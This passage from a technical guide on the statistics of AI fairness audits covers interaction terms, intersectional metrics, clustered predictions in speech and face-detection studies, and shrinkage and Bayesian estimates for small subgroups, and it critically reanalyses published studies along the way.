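A joint test can miss a single strong interaction. Suppose one product term contributes 10 to the test statistic and the other 20 terms together contribute 20, which is what chance alone would produce on average. The total of 30 is not significant, although the first term would be if tested alone. If the auditor already suspects a problem at one intersection, it is better to specify it in advance and test it separately. When a joint test is significant, comparing each cell's observed accuracy with the main-effects model's prediction shows which cells are responsible.

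A non-significant interaction is not a good reason to drop the product terms and report only main effects. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, say that p-value cutoffs and small samples leave many science education studies with no interaction terms, which they argue can hide differences that matter in practice. Interactions usually need much more data to detect than main effects, so a non-significant result is often weak evidence that there is no interaction. The confidence interval is more informative. In the running example, the odds ratio for women in B could be anywhere from 23% lower to 11% higher than the one for women in A.

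### Interactions among three attributes

A three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions. The invented accuracies below add age to sex and group.

| | Men in A | Women in A | Men in B | Women in B | Contrast in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 92% | 88% | 84% | 78% | −2 | +0.06 |
| Older | 88% | 82% | 76% | 62% | −8 | −0.19 |

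The shortfall for women in B is 6 points larger among older people, so the three-way contrast is −6 points. In log-odds, the three-way interaction is −0.24. The regression estimates this interaction by including the product woman × B × older, along with every main effect and every two-way product. If younger people are the reference group, the coefficient for woman × B is +0.06 and applies only to younger people. A reader who took it as the overall interaction would miss the problem among older women in B.

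The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of attributes. Four two-valued attributes need six two-way products, four three-way products and one four-way product. In the European audit that Himmelreich and colleagues sketched, the main-effects model has 25 coefficients, and adding only the two-way products would require another 192. Many of these would be estimated from cells with few or no people. The auditor can include only the interactions there is a specific reason to test, or use a multilevel model, which estimates all the cells together.

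### Audits that mistake a sum for an interaction

Audits of language models usually test whether disadvantages compound by checking whether people with two attributes fare worse than people with either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues prove that attributes can pass this test without interacting. They measure how far each group's average answers lie from the average for everyone. Suppose a language model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the effects add, Muslim women are five points from the overall average, by Pythagoras's theorem. That is farther than women or Muslims in general, so the test flags them.

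The general proof is short. Let u and v be the shifts for two attributes, with u at least as large as v. If they add, the combination lies at u + v. It is farther from the average than u when |u + v|² is greater than |u|², which simplifies to

u · v > −½|v|²

Here u · v is the dot product, which is positive when the shifts point in similar directions. For shifts of equal size, the condition holds whenever the angle between them is less than 120°. Accuracy is a single number, so two shifts can only point the same way or opposite ways. In an accuracy audit, the test therefore flags every pair of attributes that each lower accuracy and whose effects add without interacting.

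Rahul and colleagues built their 150 artificial datasets from language models' real answers, keeping the separate effects and removing the interactions. They also added interactions of known size to see how many the test would find. They compared the test with their own method, the Additive Intersectional Screen, which measures how far each combination is from the sum of its separate effects.

| What the auditor measures | How the auditor allows for chance | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
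|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffle everyone's identities | 66.1 | 48% |
| Worse than each attribute alone | Keep separate effects, remove interactions | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum | Keep separate effects, remove interactions | 0.09 | 84% |

Shuffling identities removes all the effects of identity, so a combination can stand out just because its separate attributes matter. The alternative keeps each person's additive prediction and randomly flips the sign of the residual, which cancels any interaction. This fixes the false positives, but the usual test still misses two thirds of the planted interactions, especially those that move a group's answers in a new direction rather than farther from the average. The 84% figure is probably too high, because the planted pattern consisted of combinations that the researchers' own method had already found in real answers.

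Rahul and colleagues next audited 13 open-weight language models with 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. The models answered 82 questionnaire items about every persona, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". When the researchers summarized the answers as nine personality and mental health scores, their method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations of two attributes, or 3.0%. The usual test flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine combinations were on both lists.

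A third of the flags involved combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation, although these made up under 2% of all combinations. Queer transgender personas and heterosexual transgender personas were flagged in all 13 models. The effects were small. A typical model gave a queer transgender persona 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the two labels' separate effects would predict.

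To test whether the labels themselves cause an effect, the researchers also changed two labels at a time in otherwise identical personas. They reproduced the interaction for queer transgender personas in all 13 models. In 12 of the models, they also found an interaction between being poor and being Dalit, a member of a historically excluded caste group. The main audit had too few personas in each combination of caste and economic status to detect this second interaction.

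Only about half of the combinations flagged by the audit reappeared in a new sample of personas. Rewording the prompts often weakened or removed the lower anxiety that models attributed to queer transgender personas, so the existence of an interaction was more stable than its direction. Rounding also caused false flags. On artificial answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, the method raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, or 40% under the stricter, preregistered count. The published alternatives did so in at least 73%. The audit's most important limit is that it measured which traits models attribute to people, but not how often those attributions are correct or whether they cause harm.

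An accuracy audit doesn't need the new distance measure, because it has one outcome instead of nine or 82. The main-effects model and the product-term model both include the separate effects, so comparing them tests only the interaction. The study does show why a linear probability model needs standard errors that allow for unequal variance. On unrounded answers summarized as nine scores, linear regressions with product terms gave false positives in 36% of datasets when they used ordinary standard errors, but in 9% when they used the corrected ones.

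### Fairness metrics that combine the two

Fairness metrics for intersections often lack an interaction term, so they don't test whether disadvantages compound. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced differential fairness, which limits the ratio between the outcome probabilities of any two subgroups. Other metrics compare the best-off subgroup with the worst-off.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested intersectional fairness metrics on simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people. They built five datasets, with no bias, bias on one attribute, separate biases on gender and race, a bias only at the intersection, and both separate and intersectional biases. All four metrics they applied to the decisions were higher for separate biases than for the purely intersectional bias. The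 metrics rose when they strengthened either kind of bias.

The higher scores for separate biases are weak evidence. Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset once and chose the bias strengths themselves, using 0.85 and 0.90 for the separate biases and 2.00 for the intersectional one. They also defined interactions in terms of probabilities but added the biases inside a rule that approves a loan when a score passes a threshold. Biases added inside such a rule don't generally have additive effects on probabilities.

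Their definition of purely intersectional discrimination is also too narrow, because it excludes a bias against Black women alone. The definition requires an interaction but no average difference by gender or by race, and such a bias would lower the average for women. With equal numbers in each cell, the definition can be met only if Black women fare exactly as well as white men, and white women exactly as well as Black men.

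Simple arithmetic supports their main conclusion better than the simulation does. In the opening table, the model whose gaps add up and the model with a gap only at the intersection both have accuracies ranging from 70% to 90%. A metric equal to 1 minus the ratio of the lowest accuracy to the highest is therefore 0.22 for both models, so it can't distinguish an interaction of zero from one of −20 points.

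*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) takes the opposite approach and calls a model intersectionally fair when the sensitive attributes have no joint influence on its output. If joint influence means an interaction in percentage points, the model whose gaps add up would pass, even though it is 20 points less accurate for women in B than for men in A. The paper notes that the goal is usually fairness on single attributes as well. Publishing each cell's accuracy with the interaction contrast lets readers check both.

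The distinction can matter in law. Kanubala and Valera note that people who face separate biases on race and gender can bring a complaint on each ground. When the bias exists only at the intersection, they may have no case on either ground, and US and European law often doesn't recognize a combined claim. The women who sued General Motors were in this position.

### The objection that intersectionality is not an interaction

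Many scholars of intersectionality would deny that a product term measures it. Van Dusen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who treats race, class and gender as interdependent markers of power that shape one another. The audit regression treats being a woman and being in B as separate causes, and its product term measures what their separate effects don't explain. Van Dusen and colleagues also want models to account for institutions, such as how a course is taught, as well as the categories people belong to. An audit regression on demographics alone leaves out who chose the training data, who set the threshold and who is harmed by an error.

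Scale dependence strengthens the objection. The sign of the interaction sometimes depends on whether the auditor subtracts percentages or log-odds, but that choice can't determine whether women in B face a distinctive injustice. On Crenshaw's account, women can have a grievance even when the interaction is zero.

These are good reasons not to treat a significant β₃ as proof of intersectional discrimination, or a non-significant one as proof of its absence. The test can still help a developer decide what to fix. If the gaps are additive, removing the separate problems for women and for group B would also remove the extra errors for women in B. If the interaction is negative, some of those errors would remain, and the developer would need to look for a cause specific to that group, such as too few women in B in the training data. In either case, the model is wrong for 30% of women in B, and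 whether that is acceptable doesn't depend on the interaction.

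## Handling repeated predictions on the same people or test items

In the running example, the interaction contrast is −5 points, with a 95% interval of −7.9 to −2.1. That interval assumes 16,000 independent predictions. Suppose the data instead cover 800 people with 20 predictions each. If the model is less accurate for someone's accent or face, it will probably get many of that person's 20 cases wrong, so the auditor learns less from the twentieth prediction about them than from a first prediction about someone new. Predictions that share a person, speaker, image or test case form a cluster, and analyzing them as if they were independent makes an audit look more precise than it is.

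### The design effect

The similarity of predictions within a cluster is their intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if sharing a person makes no difference, and 1 if the model is either always right or always wrong about each person. If one prediction has variance σ², the total for a cluster of m predictions has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each pair of predictions adds a covariance. Independent predictions would give mσ². The ratio of the two is

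design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of predictions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and standard errors grow by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With 20 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 16,000 predictions have an effective sample size of about 3,300. The interval for the interaction contrast widens to −11.4 to +1.4 points, which includes zero.

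Collecting more predictions from the same people soon adds little information. No matter how many predictions each person contributes, together they carry no more information than 1/ρ independent predictions, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

The formula applies to attributes that stay the same within a cluster, as sex and ethnicity do for one person's recordings. It doesn't apply to comparisons within a cluster, such as when each person records the same command in a quiet room and a noisy one. The person's accent affects both recordings and largely cancels out of the difference, so ignoring the clusters would usually make the standard error too large.

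### The speech-recognition reanalysis

Herlihy and colleagues used data from a 2020 study of racial disparities in speech recognition by Koenecke and colleagues to show how much repeated measurements from the same people matter. The data contain 4,282 audio snippets from 105 people, about 41 each, with word error rates for the systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between snippets from the same speaker, the design effect is 9.0 and the effective sample size is about 480. Doubling the number of snippets per speaker would raise the effective sample size only to about 500, while doubling the number of speakers would raise it to about 960.

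Herlihy and colleagues first treated the snippets as independent and found evidence of an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. They then averaged each speaker's error rates and analyzed the 105 averages. Race and gender each still improved the fit for all five systems, with p-values below 0.003, but there was no longer evidence of an interaction. Wider margins of error may not be the only reason for the change, because averaging also stops speakers with many snippets from dominating the estimates.

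The second analysis doesn't rule out an interaction, as Herlihy and colleagues point out. With 105 speakers in four cells, it could detect only a large one. If the outcome were whether each prediction was correct, and accuracy were around 80%, an effective sample of 480 spread evenly over the cells would estimate the interaction contrast to within about 14 percentage points. An audit that size could easily miss an interaction of 10 points.

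### Four remedies

The simplest remedy, used by Herlihy and colleagues, is to calculate each person's accuracy and fit a linear regression with one row per person. Averaging discards information about anything that varies between one person's predictions, such as background noise. Entering each person's count in a logistic regression, such as 18 correct out of 20, is not enough because the software still treats the 20 predictions as independent.

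Averaging each person's results first can change a group's accuracy as well as its margin of error. Suppose a group has nine people with 10 predictions each, of which 90% are correct, and one person with 100 predictions, of which 60% are correct. The model is right in 74% of predictions, but its accuracy averaged across people is 87%. The auditor should decide whether the audit is about the service's output (74%) or its users (87%).

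Cluster-robust standard errors change the estimated uncertainty of the audit regression's coefficients but not the coefficients themselves. For each person, the software adds up the differences between the actual outcomes and the predicted probabilities, then squares the total. If the regression gives each of a person's 20 answers a 0.7 probability of being correct, it predicts 14 correct answers. If the person has 18, the differences add up to 4, and the square is 16. With independent predictions, the square would average 20 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 4.2. The standard errors grow when the squares are generally larger than independence implies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the method as a "sliding scale" between treating each cluster as one observation and treating every prediction as independent.

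This method needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a rough minimum of 50. It gives false positive rates of 8% to 12%, instead of 5%, for analyses with 11 to 20 clusters. An audit of 1,000 people can have the same problem if only 12 belong to group B. For small evaluations of language models, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model in which accuracy varies between clusters.

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) also use the correlation to estimate the coefficients. The auditor specifies a correlation pattern, usually that any two predictions about the same person are equally correlated. The software estimates the correlation, gives less weight to each prediction about a person who has many, and calculates cluster-robust standard errors in case the pattern is wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, the group of ten people above would have an estimated accuracy of 86%, close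 to the average over people.

The fourth remedy adds random effects, which are terms for how easy each person or test item is for the model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × B + β₃ × (woman × B) + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here uᵢ is the effect for person i and vⱼ is the effect for item j. The software assumes that each set of effects follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates its spread. A regression with these terms is called a mixed-effects model.

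When many people respond to the same items, it is useful to include random effects for both people and items. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) includes them for speakers and words, and lets the effects of age, gender and pronunciation vary by word. To draw conclusions about items outside the test set, an auditor should let the accuracy gap between groups vary by item in the same way. Otherwise, the margin of error applies only to the items tested.

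Random effects can also account for running several models on the same cases. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) includes a speaker effect for this reason. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the usual paired test of two models is a special case of a random-effects model, and that clustered standard errors are too under certain conditions.

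All four remedies require knowing which predictions share a person or test item. Some published test sets don't include speaker identifiers, so an auditor who collects new data should keep an anonymous code for each person and item.

### Why GEE and random effects give different odds ratios

GEE compares the accuracy of whole groups. A random-effects coefficient compares people from different groups who have the same personal effect, such as a typical member of each group. In the invented example below, the odds ratio for such people is 0.50, and personal effects have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds.

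| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Odds ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person (random effects) | 90.0% | 81.8% | 0.50 |
| Whole group (GEE) | 79.7% | 71.6% | 0.64 |

Both odds ratios are correct, and they differ because of the non-collapsibility described earlier. Accuracy across the whole group is lower than accuracy for a typical person in it. In A, the model's accuracy on people who are easier than typical can be at most 10 points higher than on the typical person, but its accuracy on people who are harder can be far more than 10 points lower.

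Most accuracy audits measure how often each group receives wrong predictions, so they should report the whole-group figures. An auditor who uses a random effect for each person can still obtain these figures by averaging the predicted probabilities over the distribution of those effects. Setting the effects to zero, as some software does by default, would give 90% for group A instead of 79.7%.

### Counting word errors

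When the outcome is a number of errors, the auditor can use a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, combined one with a random effect for each speaker:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other variables

The first term makes expected errors proportional to the length of the recording. A binomial model would not fit, because a system can insert extra words and so make more errors than there were words spoken. The exponential of the difference between two group effects is the ratio of the groups' word error rates. Unlike an odds ratio, this ratio is the same for typical speakers as for whole groups, provided speakers vary equally within each group.

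Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with no difference between the groups. They simulated 5,000 ten-word recordings per group and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

| Speakers per group | Standard deviation of speaker effects | False positives ignoring speakers | False positives with speaker effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
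| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

The last row implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between two recordings by the same speaker. With 50 recordings per speaker, that is enough to produce a false finding in over 40% of audits.

Liu and colleagues also compared men and women on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded speech whose two test sets have 40 and 33 speakers. Without speaker effects, men's error rate was significantly lower than women's in the first set (a ratio of 0.86) and significantly higher in the second (1.34). Adding speaker effects changed the ratios to 0.88 and 1.28, and neither was significant. They concluded that the comparison needed more speakers.

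Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. In the first test set, adding speaker effects changed the ratio from 0.72 (interval 0.66 to 0.79) to 0.78 (interval 0.60 to 1.01). Liu attributes the original gap largely to individual speakers and the content of their sentences rather than to gender. The speaker adjustment alone gives little support for that explanation, because the estimate hardly moved and the new interval still includes a 40% lower error rate for men.

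Accounting for speaker effects can also reveal a gap that the raw rates don't show. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the 2021 method to Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States. One system's word error rate was 4.66% for native English speakers and 4.71% for non-native speakers. In the mixed-effects model, however, the rate for non-native speakers was 18% lower, a significant difference. This is possibly because a few speakers with very high error rates affect a group's raw rate more than the model's estimate for a typical speaker. The two comparisons can disagree when speakers vary more in one group than in the other, so an audit should report both.

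*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025), a public ranking of speech recognizers, uses a similar regression on a tenth of the Fair-Speech recordings to save computing time. If the sample kept every speaker and the correlation between recordings from the same speaker were 0.2, dropping 90% of the recordings would reduce the effective sample size by only 43%, from about 2,700 to 1,600. The number of speakers remains the main limit on precision. Fair-Speech has 749 recordings from Middle Eastern or North African people, but they come from only 17 speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) finds that some of the dataset's subgroups have too few speakers to support conclusions.

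### Five million images from 66,662 photos

The face-detection benchmark by Dooley and colleagues has far more repetition. They made 75 degraded copies of each of 66,662 photos, using 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which gave 5,066,312 images including the originals. They ran every image through three detectors, so each photo could supply 228 rows to a regression. The four main regressions had between 1.9 million and 5.0 million rows. In the one that included lighting, the Wald statistic for dim light, which the paper reports as a t-value, was 202.

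The paper describes ordinary logistic regressions and doesn't mention any adjustment for repeated photos. It mentions mixed-effects models only as a way to study causes. The published figures show that the standard errors treat the rows as independent. Among lighter-skinned people, the odds of an error were 1.80 times as high in dim light as in bright light, with a t-value of 116. That regression used only degraded copies, 225 per photo, so the 2,033 dim photos and 7,641 bright ones supplied about 2.2 million rows. The ordinary standard error formula for comparing two groups, which assumes independent rows, also gives a t-value of 116 when applied to those rows.

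If rows from the same photo had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 45.8, and t-values for characteristics of the photo or person would be 6.8 times too large. The lighting result would still be significant after correction, with a t-value of 17, but smaller effects might not be. Dooley and colleagues report that the gap between darker and lighter skin is narrower in dim light, an interaction with a t-value of −8.2. The correction would reduce this to −1.2, and any correlation above about 0.07 would make the interaction non-significant.

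Photos of the same person are also clustered. In the lighting dataset, 64 people selected "other" as their gender or gave no answer, and they appear in 966 photos, about 15 each. The largest interaction between age and gender is for people over 65 in this group, with an odds ratio of 3.39 and a t-value of 30. This estimate comes from 15 photos, which may all show one person. The degraded copies help identify which conditions cause errors, but they can't show how a detector performs on people who aren't in the photos. To measure demographic gaps, the auditor should cluster by person, which also accounts for repeated copies of the same photo.

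A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), added three academic detectors and replaced the logistic regressions with rank-based tests. These tests don't assume a particular distribution, but the standard versions still assume independent observations, so changing the test doesn't solve the problem of repeated predictions.

### Repeated runs of a language model

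A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors often run each question several times. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how often the model gets that question right, but they add no information about other questions. If an auditor runs 200 questions 50 times each and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, the 10,000 answers carry as much information as about 250 independent ones, or 200 if the model always gives the same answer to each question. The simplest solution is to average the runs for each question before calculating standard errors. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, provides clustered standard errors for the same purpose.

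In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three short texts in each of 1,081 sessions, and in most sessions asked them to match each text to its author (a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old or a 45-year-old). The three answers in a session are not independent, because a model that mismatches one text must mismatch at least one other. Under random matching, the design effect is 1.5. Lee therefore tested the models against chance using one score per session. For DeepSeek V4, whose accuracy was below chance, this gave a p-value of 0.045, while treating the answers as independent would have given about 0.01. Lee acknowledges that the study's comparisons between prompts still treat the answers as independent.

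Treating each session as an observation doesn't increase the number of authors. When the texts came with no background information, DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's text to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. This is strong evidence about how the model classifies this one text, which Lee chose because its formal style is unusual for a teenager. But an audit of accuracy by age would have only one 17-year-old in its sample, so it could not estimate how often the model misjudges teenagers in general. Lee therefore presents the work as a case study.

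## Estimating accuracy for very small groups

Herlihy and colleagues studied 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes, who fall into 32 cells defined by four racial groups, four age bands and two genders. Eight of these cells have fewer than 10 people, including one with six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half have fewer than 25. Most of the methods below borrow information from other cells, but they differ in what they borrow and in how much they let a small cell differ from the others.

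### When every prediction in a cell is correct

Suppose the model is right about all six women. Its measured accuracy for them is 100%, but this is weak evidence that the model is very accurate. It would get all six right 35% of the time if its true accuracy for them were 84%, and 12% of the time if it were 70%.

A regression that gives this cell its own coefficient has no finite solution, like the earlier face-detection regression with an error-free reference category. If the model's accuracy on this cell is p, the probability of six correct predictions is p⁶, which keeps rising as p approaches 1. A log-odds of 5 corresponds to an accuracy of 99.3% and a log-odds of 10 to 99.995%. Each increase fits the data slightly better, so the maximum-likelihood log-odds is infinite. Statisticians call this separation because the value of a variable, or a combination of variables, separates the two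 outcomes (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, *Bring More Data!*, 2019).

A regression with only main effects avoids the problem here, because the audited model makes errors on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The problem appears when the auditor adds the three-way product of race, age and gender.

The usual remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the log-likelihood. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (2023) gives the formula:

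penalized log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log|I(β)|

I(β) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. For a single cell with n predictions, it is n × p(1 − p). If k predictions are correct, the quantity to maximize becomes

p^(k + ½) × (1 − p)^(n − k + ½)

This is equivalent to adding half a correct and half an incorrect prediction to the data and using the ordinary likelihood. With k correct predictions out of n, the estimated accuracy is (k + ½)/(n + 1). For six out of six, that is 6.5/7, or 92.9%, and the log-odds is 2.56 instead of infinity.

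The same paper recommends profile-likelihood intervals over Wald intervals when data are sparse. A profile-likelihood interval contains every value whose penalized likelihood is close enough to the maximum. For the six women, it runs from 61% to 99.9%, while the Wald interval runs from 37% to 99.7%.

Firth's correction is less suitable for comparing the accuracy of large and small cells, because it pulls accuracy estimates towards 50% and moves those for small cells further. If the true accuracy were 84% in every cell, the corrected estimates would average 79.1% in cells of six people and 83.9% in cells of 600. The model would wrongly appear less accurate for small groups.

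Collecting more data is better than any correction, but the rule for when to stop can bias the estimate. Šinkovec and colleagues discuss the common advice to keep adding observations until the separation disappears. An auditor who does this stops just after finding an error. If the true accuracy is 84%, and the auditor starts with six people and continues to the first error whenever all six predictions are correct, the estimates will average 80.7%. Fixing the number of additional cases in advance avoids this bias.

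### Shrinkage

Small cells produce extreme results by chance. If a model were 84% accurate in each of eight cells with six people, there would be a 37% chance that at least one cell showed an accuracy of 50% or lower. Shrinkage reduces the number of such false alarms by moving each cell's accuracy towards the overall mean:

estimate = w × (cell's own accuracy) + (1 − w) × (mean accuracy)

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

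Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between cells, σ² is the variance of a single prediction, and n is the number of predictions in the cell. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) call the weight w the reliability of the cell's own average. In large cells, w approaches 1.

Suppose mean accuracy is 84%, τ is 5 percentage points (0.05) and σ² is 0.13. In a cell of six people, σ²/n is 0.0217, so w is 0.0025/0.0242, or about 0.10. If the model is right about three of the six, measured accuracy is 50%, which is 34 points below the mean. The estimate is 84% minus about a tenth of that difference, or 80.5%. In a much larger cell, the same measured accuracy would give an estimate much closer to 50%.

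| Predictions | Correct | Measured accuracy | Weight on the cell's own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 10% | 80.5% |
| 60 | 30 | 50% | 54% | 65.8% |
| 600 | 300 | 50% | 92% | 52.7% |

If the assumptions hold, the shrunken estimate has a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with a standard error of 14.7 points for a raw accuracy computed from six predictions.

The formula tends to overestimate accuracy for any group that the model serves unusually badly. With these settings, the estimate for a cell of six people can't fall below 75.3%, even if all six predictions are wrong. If the true accuracy is 50%, the estimates will average 80.5%. The 95% interval for three correct out of six runs from 71% to 90%, so it excludes the true value. This happens because an accuracy of 50% is nearly seven standard deviations below the mean, which makes it almost impossible under the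 formula.

The result therefore depends heavily on τ. If τ were 15 points instead of 5, the estimate for the same six people would be 66.7%. Shrinkage towards the overall mean also assumes that accuracy is unrelated to group size. This is doubtful when a group is also small in the training data, since the model may have learned less about its members. An audit that reports shrunken estimates should include the counts beside them, such as "3 of 6 correct", and show how the estimates change with a larger τ.

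### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues compare several ways to choose the amount of shrinkage. The version of the James-Stein estimator they use moves every cell the same proportion of the way towards the weighted mean, regardless of cell size. Empirical Bayes uses the weight w above and estimates τ² from the data, as the variation between cells beyond what chance would produce. If the cells vary no more than expected by chance, the estimate of τ² is zero and every cell gets the same estimated accuracy.

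Their own method, structured regression, predicts each cell's accuracy from its characteristics. For the diabetes data it uses 49 features:

- 32 indicators, one for each cell
- 10 indicators for the separate attributes (four races, four age bands and two genders)
- 7 explanatory features, namely the cell's averages for five clinical variables, such as the number of emergency visits in the previous year, and the shares of its patients who did and did not return to hospital

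The attribute indicators pool information across cells that share an attribute, and the cell indicators let any cell depart from the pattern. But there are more features than cells, so an ordinary regression would simply reproduce the raw accuracies. Structured regression instead uses the lasso, which penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. It minimizes

Σ (n/σ²) × (fitted accuracy − measured accuracy)² + λ × Σ|θ|

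The first sum runs over the cells and gives larger cells more weight. The second adds up the sizes of all the coefficients θ except the intercept. When λ is 0, the method returns the raw accuracies, and when λ is very large, every cell gets the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to nine tenths of the data and checks its predictions on the remaining tenth.

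With the other coefficients fixed, a cell's own coefficient stays at zero unless the cell's measured accuracy differs from the accuracy they predict by more than λσ²/(2n), where n is the number of people in the cell. This threshold is higher for smaller cells. If λ is 20, σ² is 0.13 and the other coefficients predict 80%, the threshold is 21.7 points for a cell of six people and 2.2 points for a cell of 60. If the model is right about four of the six, the 13-point shortfall is below the threshold and the estimate stays at 80%. If it is right about three, the estimate falls to 71.7%. In the larger cell, 30 correct out of 60 lowers the estimate to 52.2%.

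If all six predictions in a cell are correct, the variance σ² estimated from that cell alone is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Herlihy and colleagues therefore pool the variance estimates from all the cells. In their tests, intervals for the raw accuracies based on the pooled variance contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each cell's own variance missed it too often.

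Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for lasso estimates, because the lasso gains precision by accepting some bias. The researchers instead use a two-stage method, in which the lasso selects features and a second regression penalizes only the features the lasso did not select. They repeat the process with reshuffled residuals to measure how much the estimates vary.

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true accuracy in each cell. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared five methods on six measures, including accuracy and the two error rates. Structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes all had much lower average errors than the raw figures, especially in cells with 25 or fewer people. Structured regression tended to do best in these small cells, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in the larger ones.

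The fifth method, model-based metrics, estimates the distribution of the model's scores and calculates performance from it. It was less accurate than the three shrinkage methods, and its narrow intervals missed the true value too often. It also can't be used on a system that produces no scores, such as a speech recognizer. The intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as intended.

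These results are averages over many cells, so they don't show how the methods perform for a single cell where the model is far less accurate than elsewhere. Herlihy and colleagues warn that applications with different kinds of data need further validation. They also advise against interpreting the lasso coefficients, which varied too much in preliminary experiments. The method is therefore less useful for identifying which attribute lowers a cell's accuracy than for estimating that accuracy.

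### Bayesian models of the cells

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses such models to estimate how often each cell receives a particular outcome, such as a "high risk" label. An auditor can apply the same models to accuracy by using the correctness indicator as the outcome. The posterior gives, for instance, the probability that a group's accuracy is below a chosen minimum.

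Groups shrink quickly with each added attribute. In the Adult census data, the smallest group by gender has 9,216 people, the smallest by gender and nationality has 963, and the smallest by gender, nationality and race has five.

The simplest model adds α imaginary cases of each outcome to every cell. For six correct predictions out of six, α = 1 gives 7/8, or 87.5%, and α = ½ gives the same 92.9% as Firth's correction. This prevents impossible values but uses no information from other cells.

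Their hierarchical logistic regression does share information. It predicts each cell's log-odds from its separate attributes, then lets the cell deviate:

log-odds for cell j = c + β × (attributes of cell j) + deviation of cell j

The deviations follow a normal distribution around zero, and the model estimates their standard deviation from the data. The estimate for a small cell stays close to the prediction from its attributes, while the estimate for a large cell can move away from it.

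Foulds and colleagues tested how well several models could estimate differential fairness from 1% of the data. Differential fairness is expressed as ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two cells' outcome probabilities. The table shows the average distance between these estimates and the value the models produced with the full data.

| Method | Error in ε, Adult | Error in ε, COMPAS |
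|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Imaginary cases added | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, main effects only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Weighted average of all models | 1.49 | 0.84 |

An error of 2.11 means the estimated ratio was typically wrong by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.4 for an error of 0.34. But Bayesian methods did not always help. On COMPAS, the weighted average was less accurate than the raw shares, and so were Bayesian versions of two other models. The benchmark was the median of all the models' full-data estimates, so a low error can reflect agreement with the other models as well as accuracy.

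The hierarchical model was the most dependable choice. It was the only method that beat both the raw shares and the imaginary-cases model at predicting held-out data in every test, although it never had the best predictions in any of them.

Calculating the largest gap between cells separately for every draw from the posterior tends to exaggerate it, because random variation makes some cell look unusually bad in each draw. In tests with simulated outcomes, Foulds and colleagues found that the median of these gaps was sometimes far from the true value. Averaging each cell's probability over the draws before comparing the cells was more accurate.

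### A random effect for each cell

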